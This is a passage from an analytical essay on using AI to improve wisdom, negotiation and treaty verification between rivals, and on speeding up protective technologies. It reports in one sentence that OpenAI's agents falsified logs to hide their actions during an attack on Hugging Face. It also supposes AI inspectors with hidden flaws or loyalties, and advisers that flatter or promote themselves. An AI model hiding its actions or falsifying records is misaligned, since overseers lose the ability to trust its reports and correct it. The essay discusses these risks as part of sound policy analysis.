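This last failure matters in the example of two rivals deciding whether to build a dangerous technology. In the version where getting ahead alone is worth little, each side abstains if it is confident enough that the other will abstain too. Two trusted advisers could give them that confidence by issuing the same warning, but the rivals might lose it if one adviser played down the danger.

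In the original version with a 5% risk, building is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. Even an adviser that reasons flawlessly on behalf of one side would therefore have to tell it to build unless it could get a binding agreement. For Goldhaber's conclusion to hold, the advisers must also either care about both sides or be able to find an agreement that both sides will keep.

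### Methods for making advice wiser

Goldhaber suggests tests of epistemic virtue, which would check whether an AI has the reasoning habits people want in an adviser, such as honesty and good calibration. As an illustration, testers could ask about the risky programme twice, once posing as a minister who favors it and once as a minister who opposes it. If the recommendation changed with the minister, the testers would know something was wrong even without knowing the right answer. But an adviser that gave the same wrong answer each time could still pass. Goldhaber also wants a shared, open body of knowledge that different advisers could reason from, so that people could trace where the reasoning of two advisers diverges.

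In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. It attracted 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, distinguished between using AI to improve human thinking and making AI itself wise.

Several entries pursue the first goal. Yetter-Chappell, the philosopher who argued with Thorstad about small probabilities, proposed a map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered. Maximilian Noichl built a small version for the philosophy of AI. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley recommended giving governments systems that answer the questions officials should have asked. Such a system might tell the minister in the example to think about other countries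 before the budget. It could begin by summarising what human experts say and take on more of the work as it improved.

Other entries are about making AI wise. Chris Leong compared several methods, including training AI to imitate people who seem wise and working out what wisdom is from first principles. Gabriel Recchia proposed collecting examples of more specific skills, such as noticing errors and misleading statements. This is less ambitious, but it avoids having to decide who is wise, and people can often check whether a statement is misleading.

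Rudolf Laine, whose essays won the largest prize, distinguishes between solving a problem by searching through the options on the spot and relying on past experience. Much wisdom comes from experience, such as customs that have worked for generations. Laine argues that experience becomes relatively less useful when the world changes quickly, as it would with advanced AI. An unprecedented AI programme would have little experience to draw on, and he suggests that simulations might partly replace it.

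Oscar Delaney argued against making AI wise, at least if wisdom means good intuitions that nobody can justify, because people need to be able to check an early powerful AI's reasons for what it proposes. Manley largely agreed and added that the more openly an AI reasons, the more it helps people to think for themselves. This seems right for the risky programme, because a government can do little with the advice "Don't build it" unless it can examine the reasons and explain them to voters.

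The competition produced more ideas than results. Andreas Stuhlmüller, another judge, wanted work that clarified the concepts, used sound reasoning and connected to experiments. He estimated that the essays had, on average, one to one and a half of these three features.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or the situation is unprecedented. The risky programme has both difficulties. People often handle such problems with rules of thumb, but the rules conflict. "Save as many lives as you can" might support the programme, while "avoid the worst case" would rule it out.

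Managing these conflicts takes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A wise person notices what they don't know and looks for it, chooses between conflicting rules to suit the situation, and checks whether the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI is particularly weak at this, often inventing an answer when it should admit ignorance. They suggest training models first to recognise what a situation calls for, such as humility, and then to act on it. Designers could also make a model stop and seek outside verification whenever its confidence drops below a threshold.

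Such a threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Designers can check this for forecasts by counting how many come true, but they can't check judgments about values this way, so Dai's problem applies again. Johnson and colleagues propose testing AIs on the kind of dilemma psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people, with raters scoring the reasoning. This would show whether an AI reasons the way people think a wise person would. They leave open how people could tell if an AI became wiser than humans.

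### The dispute over delegating philosophy

Dai and MacAskill both want to slow AI development, but they disagree about how much people can rely on AI for philosophy. In an online exchange, Dai argued that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people will probably leave at least one serious problem unsolved, aside from AI takeover. MacAskill favors pausing when AI reaches roughly human level. He also sees ways to make progress without a pause, such as training AI for these problems so that its help arrives months earlier, and getting the most important decision-makers to listen to the results.

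Part of the dispute is about how much a short pause would achieve. MacAskill thinks each extra month is worth less than the one before. If the value grows with the logarithm of the time available, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to bring about.

Dai replies that people may have to solve several problems, and that solving most of them may not be enough. To illustrate, he compares f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), which could be the chance of solving one problem after a pause of length x, with f(x)⁴, the chance of solving four such problems if they are independent. With x in years, his formulas give these results:

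| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The first decade of a pause helps most when there is one problem to solve, but with four problems the second decade adds slightly more than the first, so stopping early loses much of the benefit. Even with four, a short pause is useful, because the first year alone adds nearly two percentage points to the chance of solving them all.

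The deeper disagreement is about who would check the AI's work. Dai thinks MacAskill's approach could backfire badly because only human judgment can measure progress on these problems, and people tend to be overconfident about their own solutions. He also asks what happens if leaders can't or shouldn't trust what the AI tells them.

Defenders of delegation can reply that the alternative is to rely on fallible people, not ideal philosophers. One participant in the exchange, who agreed with Dai that a pause would be best, asked MacAskill whether he thought today's Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the American president or the general public. Dai answered that AIs might give very different answers to different people. Adelstein thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if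 that isn't possible, he expects AI to get closer to the right answers than people do.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, describes two methods for training AIs to do philosophy well. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they could write. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Adelstein admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

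In the second method, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test which ways work best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the AIs that reason in those ways philosophical questions. This is a sensible way to eliminate bad reasoners. But two AIs could both correctly put the programme's risk at 0.2% and still disagree about future generations, and no test in a checkable field would show which of them to believe. Adelstein concedes that correct moral views may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

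Dai's caution therefore seems justified for conclusions that people have to take on trust. It is a much weaker objection to using AI to find arguments, which people can often check. The three experts agreed almost exactly about Aunt Dahlia, even though the wider question of how facts relate to values remains open.

### The Long Reflection

Ord proposes leaving the hardest questions for later. He wants humanity first to reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity would then begin the Long Reflection, a period in which people take as long as they need to work out what kind of future would be best. Ordinary life and other projects would continue, but people would avoid irreversible steps until they had thought them through.

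Under these conditions, people could spend decades examining a single argument from an AI, compare AI advisers trained in different ways, and change their minds. Governments would not have to decide how much future generations matter in time for the next budget.

The government in the example does not have this option, because the Long Reflection begins only once the danger is over. It could still borrow part of the idea by preferring choices it can later reverse. If it waits, it can still build the programme in ten years, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This makes waiting attractive to people with very different moral views, but it does not remove the need to weigh values. If the 50 million lives are spread evenly over thirty years, each year of delay loses about 1.7 million of them.

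Dai doubts that time to reflect would be enough, even if humanity were safe. People disagree about which arguments are good, many have little ability or desire to reflect on their values, and moral views are partly a way of competing for status. He thinks people first need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. That is a very high standard, and science has managed without universal agreement about its methods. But science can correct its mistakes by experiment, and Dai is right that philosophy has nothing comparable. A government can also safely think slowly only if its rivals do the same.

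## Negotiation, verification and commitment between rivals

Rivals who want to slow down together need an agreement that each expects the other to keep. Forethought hopes that AI could help them find terms, check compliance and perhaps punish violations. How much this would help depends on why such agreements fail.

### Fear and shifting power

Even states that arm only to protect themselves can alarm their rivals into arming too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger of this security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can build fortresses, for example, without threatening its neighbours, because fortresses can't be used to invade. But when attack has the advantage and weapons all look alike, even peaceful states have a reason to strike first.

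Advanced AI seems close to the dangerous case. A model that helps a country find and fix flaws in its own software can also help it find and exploit flaws in a rival's. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay that draws on Jervis's framework, argues more hopefully that AI would let states deploy huge numbers of precisely constrained weapons and verify the constraints, which would favor defense and make stability less dependent on trust. But some of the constraints would presumably be in software, which the owner could change overnight.

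States that can see each other's weapons perfectly may still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Fearon used this commitment problem to explain preventive war, and the political scientist Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power make it hard to solve.

Suppose two states dispute a resource that yields 100 in each of two periods. Each side loses 20 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. Today the declining state has a 70% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 from a war. In the second period its chance will be only 10%. It could then expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 from a war, so the rising state will not have to give it anything. The rising state can offer at most the whole 100 in the first period, which is less than 120, so the declining state attacks.

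Both states could have done better than war, from which the rising state expects 40 and the declining state 120. If the rising state handed over 100 now and 30 later, it would keep 70 and the declining state would get 130. But the rising state has no reason to hand over the 30 once it is strong.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could expect 30 from a war in the second period. It could count on getting at least that much by bargaining, so it would have no reason to attack now. A slower shift in power can therefore prevent this war, as can anything that guarantees what the declining state will receive later.

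### Searching for terms

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how automated negotiation might work. Each side explains what it wants to an AI delegate, which asks questions when it is unsure. The delegates then communicate through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive confidential information from both sides without passing it on. The mediator looks for deals that everyone would like, and each delegate brings its side a proposal with an analysis of how hard it would be to get a better deal.

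This would help most with complicated deals. Twenty yes-or-no issues allow about a million possible packages, and human negotiators have time to consider only a few. In the example, a mediator might notice that the rising state could build some of its new data centers on the declining state's territory. The declining state could seize them if the payment of 30 never came, so it would not have to rely on a promise.

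But a mediator can't stop the parties from bluffing. Forethought concedes that "impossibility theorems" apply here, the best known of which is by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Suppose one state would lose between 0 and 100 from making a concession, and its rival would gain between 0 and 100. Each state knows only its own number, and all values are equally likely. If both take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises the deal, even the best possible mediator has to reject every deal in which the gain exceeds the loss by less than 25. If it accepted them, the parties would benefit from lying to it.

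The mediator would therefore miss 44% of the deals that could make both states better off. These are the least valuable deals, so the parties would still get 84% of the possible gains. Avoiding a nuclear war is worth so much to both sides that they should usually still reach a deal, but two governments negotiating a modest limit on research might well fail to agree.

Forethought hopes to design mediators so that lying rarely helps, or so that the parties can't easily tell when it would. It admits that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, and that a delegate might tell the side it represents what that side wants to hear. It suggests starting with small matters such as office temperature.

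AI arbitrators could settle disputes about whether someone had broken the agreement. Forethought thinks current models can already do a basic version of this, but that handling conflicting digital evidence about physical events is still an unsolved problem. A dispute over a secret laboratory would depend on that kind of evidence.

### Inspection without spying

Inspections can reveal far more than whether a state is keeping its promises, so states resist them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes, but Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying. That summer the two governments and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and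 under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, but continued testing underground.

Structured transparency is meant to solve this problem by letting an inspector learn only the answer to an agreed question. Physicists at Princeton have shown how this could work for nuclear warheads. To confirm that a warhead is genuine, the inspector sends neutrons through it into a set of detectors. The owner has already loaded the detectors with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform count that reveals nothing about its design.

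The owner could try to load the detectors so that a fake would pass. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a warhead known to be genuine, and decides at random which detectors to use for which warhead. In 2016 the physicists successfully tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes, though not on real warheads.

An AI auditor could do something similar with documents and code. In Forethought's sketch, two organisations hire the auditor together and agree on the questions it will answer. It reads all of one organisation's data, requests anything important that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both. The operators then delete the data from its servers, whereas a human inspector would remember any secrets in it. Under a treaty on AI, the auditor might check whether anybody had trained a model above an agreed size since the last inspection.

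Both governments would have to trust the auditor, and neither would trust one that the other had built alone. They could build ten identical machines together, choose one at random for the inspection, and let each side take some of the others apart. This would probably expose tampering with several of the machines. It would not help if the AI model on all of them had learned to overlook a certain kind of site, because nobody can reliably find such a flaw in a large model.

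*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty partly because people can't trust AI made with today's training methods not to take power if it were able to. The same doubt applies to AI inspectors, although an inspector that only answers agreed questions needs much less power than a superintelligence would have.

### How good detection has to be

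The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the classic example of a treaty without verification. Its members promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Other countries learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another scientist who defected, later said he had believed that the Americans were violating the ban on biological weapons too. Inspections might therefore have reassured the Soviets about the Americans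 as well as exposing the Soviet programme.

A breach stops being worthwhile once the chance that inspections detect it exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from an undetected breach and L is the loss from a detected one. If G is 10 and L is 50, a detection probability of more than one in six is enough. If the breach would win lasting dominance worth 1,000 and L is still 50, the probability has to exceed 95%.

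Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with breaches of the first kind, because a few hidden missiles matter little when both sides have thousands. A secret project to build superintelligence might be a breach of the second kind.

Several imperfect verification methods can together have a high chance of catching a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, with measures ranging from detecting hidden access built into chips to protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. If each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 98% of the time.

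But a government that wants to cheat will look for a place where most of the layers don't work. Devices attached to declared chips can't monitor an undeclared site. If only two of the six layers worked there, the chance of detection would fall to 75%, and the attempt at dominance would be worth 0.25 × 1,000 − 0.75 × 50, or about 212. At that level of detection, cheating is unattractive only if the prize is below 150. Early detection could reduce the prize, since a rival that discovers the project soon enough can catch up or stop it.

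The commentator Dave Friedman criticises one ambitious plan on similar grounds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He notes that the plan seeks declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. If the world had ten million advanced chips, the other 1% would be 100,000 chips, about as many as the largest AI data centers had in 2024.

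Large data centers are easier to find than germ laboratories because they use so much electricity. But this advantage may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. A treaty would then have to cover smaller and smaller sites to prevent the same danger.

### What works today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. That is a much harder test than most existing verification components have faced.

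| Task | In use or tested | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centers | Satellite images, power use and records of chip sales | Reliably finding sites that a government tries hard to hide |
| Proving which software a chip runs | Security features in commercial chips | Chips that resist tampering by a government that owns them |
| Checking how a developer trained a model | Experiments with the training records of small models | Checks on the largest models that keep their contents secret |
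| Monitoring a site continuously | Inspectors and sensors at nuclear and missile sites | Tamper-proof monitors on most of the world's AI chips |
| Inspecting secret documents and code | AI that searches and summarises documents | An AI inspector that two hostile governments both trust |

Friedman reports that, by the AI 2040 project's own assessment, many of the systems it needs don't exist, and core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is not on track. He also objects that even with such verification, the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. That is true, but a treaty can be useful if it reduces how much trust the parties need, and governments signed the 1963 test ban treaty without fully trusting each other.

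### Agents that can read each other's code

Agreements would be easier if each side could see exactly what the other would do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which the players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's code. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player could gain by submitting a different one.

The earlier example of a technology with a 5% risk of catastrophe is a prisoner's dilemma in which both rivals build and get −10, although both would get 0 if they abstained. Suppose each rival submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, abstain. Otherwise, build." Both programs abstain, and both rivals get 0. If one rival submitted a program that always builds, the other's program would build too, and the first rival would get −10. So the two can cooperate even if they play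 only once and have no outside enforcer.

Comparing code word for word is fragile, because a stray comma would keep two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Researchers have since designed programs that cooperate with any program they can prove will cooperate in return.

For this to work between states, a government would have to let a program make the decision and show its complete code to the rival. It would also have to prove that this program was really in control, that no minister or general could override it, and that no other program was running a secret project elsewhere. The rival would have to understand the code, which is easy with a two-line program, but nobody can work out what a large neural network will do in every situation by looking at its billions of numbers. The more a government revealed, the easier it would be for the rival to find weaknesses to attack.

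A more realistic version would use a short program for a single purpose, such as shutting down a data center if its monitors stop reporting. Some processors have a sealed area where the program could run. The machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see or change what happens there, and outsiders can get cryptographic proof of which code it contains. But in 2025 researchers with physical access broke this protection on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. A government suspected of violating a treaty would usually have physical access too.

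Programs like these can also make threats credible. Suppose one rival shows the other a program that will build unless it receives a payment of 9. The second rival gets −10 if it refuses and −9 if it pays and both abstain, so it pays. The first rival gets 9, although both could have had 0 without the threat.

This gives each rival a reason to commit first. In such a commitment race, each might adopt its demands before reading the other's program. Both would then refuse to pay, and both would build and end up at −10. Careful thought is a disadvantage in this race because it takes time.

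### Treaties that AI enforces

Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI could enforce some parts of a treaty as well as monitor them. Automatic enforcement would make a promise more credible, because a party that later regretted it could not simply refuse to comply. It would also make false alarms more dangerous. An AI that checked 100 sites every day and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would flag an innocent party three or four times a year. People would need time to investigate before any serious penalty, and a guilty party could use that time to get further ahead.

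In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that the world's major powers could create a far more powerful kind of enforcement by jointly setting up an institution run by advanced AI and giving it the means to defend itself. The institution could keep many copies of its instructions and compare them to correct errors, so its aims would not drift as those of human institutions do. They think it could pursue those aims for an extremely long time.

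An enforcer like this could in principle end security dilemmas among the states under it. No state would need to fear a rival's weapons if the enforcer was stronger than all the states and was certain to stop an attack. The rising state could also make a binding promise to pay the 30, which would solve the commitment problem in the example.

The most dangerous moment would probably be while states were setting up the arrangement. Each would have to be sure the AI had no hidden loyalty to a rival, and a state that expected the arrangement to weaken it permanently would have a strong reason to attack first. The founders would also have to write rules for technologies nobody had invented yet. Narrow rules would let states compete with weapons the rules didn't cover, while broad rules would leave the AI to decide what counted as a danger, effectively making it a world government.

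People could also commit themselves too early. Suppose an enforcer built today has a 5% chance of a disastrous, uncorrectable flaw, and ten more years of research would cut this to 1%. If existential risk is otherwise 20% per century, waiting ten years adds a risk of about 2.2%, for a total of 3.2%, which is lower than the 5% from acting at once. If research would reduce the chance of a flaw only to 4%, acting at once would be slightly safer.

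Less powerful tools leave people free to change their minds, so they can't guarantee lasting peace. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years to check what left it. The treaty still collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Friedman argues that verification can't give states a reason to keep accepting an agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

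### Whom the tools would help

Small groups could use the same tools against everyone else. Forethought worries that AI companies might collude, that criminals might organise more easily, and that a few people might use confidential coordination tools to plan a coup. Plotters fear that one of them will inform on the others, and an AI that secretly checked everyone's loyalty could remove much of that fear.

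It replies that people should build "defense-favoured" versions of these tools instead of speeding up all of them. It argues that the benefits are very large, partly because the rest of society could use the tools to organise against people who abuse them. It adds that some coordination tools may be close to necessary, because without them competition will push AI developers to race as fast as they can. It also proposes tools that, if widely available, would help people find weaknesses in constitutions and treaties before anyone exploits them.

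Large groups may benefit more than small ones from easier communication, because they have far more pairs of members who might need to reach an understanding. Ten people have only 45 such pairs, while 1,000 people have 499,500. But the main thing small groups of plotters lack is trust, and the confidential verification that arms control needs would also provide that.

A sensible rule might be to keep the inspected data secret but make the existence and terms of every agreement public. Governments could then inspect each other's laboratories, but plotters could not legally use the same service. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which versions of the technology are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

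### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most for an agreement on AI, have only begun to talk. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. In late September, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the first session had just taken place.

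When Xi visited Washington that week, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

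Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

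Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would monitor compliance. This would be very hard to do. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update can allow a drone that used to wait for an officer's approval to attack without it. Even if an officer has to press a button, outsiders can't tell whether that officer had time to think.

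The incident channel is more practical. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

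Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident, so the message would need supporting evidence. Even an honest government might not have good evidence. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

The United States has begun to monitor its own companies. Six of them agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors.

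Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can manage at present. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid limits that might lock in the other's advantage.

Their dispute over chips already resembles a security dilemma. The United States announced new restrictions on AI chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them to strain relations. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions may protect the American lead for a while, but they also give China more reason to make its own chips. Monitoring features built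 into American chips would then not help verify what China does.

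## The order in which protective tools and dangers arrive

Most of the tools an AI treaty would need don't exist yet, while the systems it would restrict keep improving. Differential acceleration means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to the risk-increasing ones they counter, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of "differential technological development". In a 2019 passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, he recommends slowing harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest how governments, companies and philanthropists could use the idea. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, defend against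 it or replace it. For example, carbon capture makes a coal plant less harmful, while solar panels replace it. The 2022 paper presents the approach as one way to generate options, not as a substitute for governing technology more broadly.

All this assumes that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that the order is often an accident. For example, long sea voyages did not have to begin before vaccines existed. He thinks the opposite order would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, although the Europeans would also have had to share the vaccines. He takes seriously Bostrom's conjecture that, if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology allows. In that case, people can't avoid dangerous technologies forever, but they can influence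 what protection they have when the dangers arrive.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has popularized the related idea of defensive acceleration, which favors technologies that help people protect themselves over those that help them attack. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes Forethought's proposal as a version of this idea that covers only AI and focuses on existential risks rather than on defending society in general.

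### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Forethought's first suggested method is to provide data. Developers need examples of good work to train a model on and a way to grade what it produces. For example, someone could start by collecting a dataset of known mistakes to help AI steer leaders away from terrible decisions, or publish a test of how good automated negotiators' deals are to encourage better ones. A good test gives companies a target and sometimes allows a system to train itself, as AlphaGo did by playing the board game Go against itself.

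The second is scaffolding, the program around the model. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but Forethought thinks it can still be worth building if the improvement comes at a critical time. Metaculus' estimate for forecasting suggests that scaffolding might gain nine months.

Developers can also spend more computing power on a tool. As AI does more of the research, progress in a field will depend more on how much computing power company leaders and governments assign to it. Persuading a few of these decision-makers could therefore speed up progress more than hiring many researchers would.

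Finally, people can remove barriers to adoption. A tool that works well may still need a simpler interface, better privacy protection or a brand that officials trust. Government departments can also start preparing to adopt a tool while it is still being developed.

Forethought recommends that perhaps around 30% of people in the existential risk field focus on this work now, and thinks the right share could later exceed half. It reasons that these people could direct a great deal of AI labour, that few others are doing the work, and that many projects can proceed in parallel, whereas political campaigners compete for the attention of the same few decision-makers. These are decent reasons to expand a small field, but they don't imply a particular percentage, and Forethought doesn't calculate one.

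### What a few months are worth

Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could matter a lot if it reverses the order in which two capabilities arrive. Suppose a new kind of AI makes it easier to create pandemic viruses, leading to a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per month until a protective tool arrives six months later.

| Change | Months without protection | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
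| None | 6 | 3.0% |
| Tool arrives 3 months earlier | 3 | 1.5% |
| Danger arrives 3 months later | 3 | 1.5% |
| Tool arrives 3 months earlier, danger 1 month earlier | 4 | 2.0% |
| Both arrive 3 months earlier | 6 | 3.0% |

Bringing the tool forward by three months halves the total risk. Each month gained lowers the risk by about half a percentage point until the tool arrives before the danger, after which bringing it forward more doesn't lower the risk any further.

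The order matters more if the danger comes all at once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up over time, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Suppose the new AI instead poses a step risk, a 3% chance of catastrophe on the day it is released unless the tool is ready. Finishing the tool three months sooner removes the whole 3% if it would otherwise arrive two months after the AI, but achieves nothing if it would arrive six months after.

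Planners will rarely know whether speeding up a protective tool would make it arrive before the danger instead of after it. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it, a three-month speed-up would have a one-in-eight chance of doing so. On average, it would reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, which is a lot for a few months of work.

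In all of these cases the gain happens only once. The tool was coming anyway, so speeding it up makes humanity more likely to reach the world that follows, but doesn't make that world any safer. Thorstad's model estimates the value of this kind of action. If nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, raising the chance of survival by 1.5 percentage points is worth about 1.5v when the post-peril risk is 1% per century, and about 15v when it is 0.1%, where v is the value of one century.

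A lasting gain requires a tool that keeps the risk very low. If the tool cut the monthly risk fiftyfold, from 0.5% to 0.01%, the remaining risk would still add up to another 1.5% in about twelve years and to 11% over a century. To reduce the risk to 0.1% per century, the tool would have to cut the original monthly risk about 6,000-fold.

Even optimists about epistemic tools don't usually claim an effect this large. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden writes that if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover, his estimate of that risk would more than halve. He thinks most of the danger comes from mistakes, because very few powerful people want AI to take over. Halving the risk would be a great achievement, but ending the time of perils would take many more reductions of that size.

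### Delaying the danger instead

In the table, delaying the danger by three months has the same result as bringing the tool forward. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that introducing a technology slowly also gives people time to learn how harmful it is.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus on speeding up protective tools rather than delaying dangerous technologies. Almost everyone can support a beneficial tool, whereas delaying a technology means opposing people who want it, often for good reasons. One team can also build a tool without anyone else's agreement, but if one company abandons a dangerous project, another can take it up.

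Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide. They tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the rewards are large, or when many parties are involved. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield, but decades of laws against recreational drugs have not stopped people from making them. AI is a mixed case by these standards, because training the most powerful models takes very large data centers, but the rewards are large and several countries are competing for them.

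Slowing down can also increase total risk if it prolongs a dangerous period. Suppose slower development halves the monthly risk in the example to 0.25%, but the researchers building the protective tool also rely on AI, so they need 15 months instead of six. The total risk then rises from 3.0% to about 3.7%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of AI development. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate, a fixed ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The size and even the direction of such effects depend on how the model represents danger and safety research, so the result is more a reason to design slowdowns carefully than to reject them.

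### When AI builds the tools

The ways to get protective tools built sooner may change as AI takes over more research. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden published in April 2026, argues that the main obstacle to better epistemic tools used to be the quality of the underlying models and is now more often a lack of effort to build them. Once AI can do most of the design, programming and testing, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build powerful tools quickly.

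That might let a government that recognised a danger late still get a useful tool in time. But it also removes an advantage that responsible developers have today. Building a good system for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Computing power is available to anyone who can pay for it, including people who want to pass off propaganda as neutral analysis.

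Getting people to use and trust the right tools then becomes the harder part. In the timing example, finishing a tool in month three brings no benefit if governments don't adopt it until month six. Trust takes time to earn, and AI can't speed that up as easily as it speeds up programming. A forecasting system can earn trust through a public track record, but there is no comparable way to show that a system for clarifying difficult ideas works.

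Forethought worries about "trust lock-in". People use tools they trust, and widespread use makes a tool more trusted, so an early but mediocre adviser could become very hard to replace, especially if it praises itself and criticises its rivals. To prevent this, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how each tool works and measure what it does. It suggests that well-meaning organisations with little money publish evaluations of other people's tools, which is cheaper than building their own.

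This seems to be in tension with getting early versions into use. Forethought replies that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, so it may as well be a good one. That is convincing if a worse tool is about to appear, but waiting for a better version might be wiser if nobody else is close.

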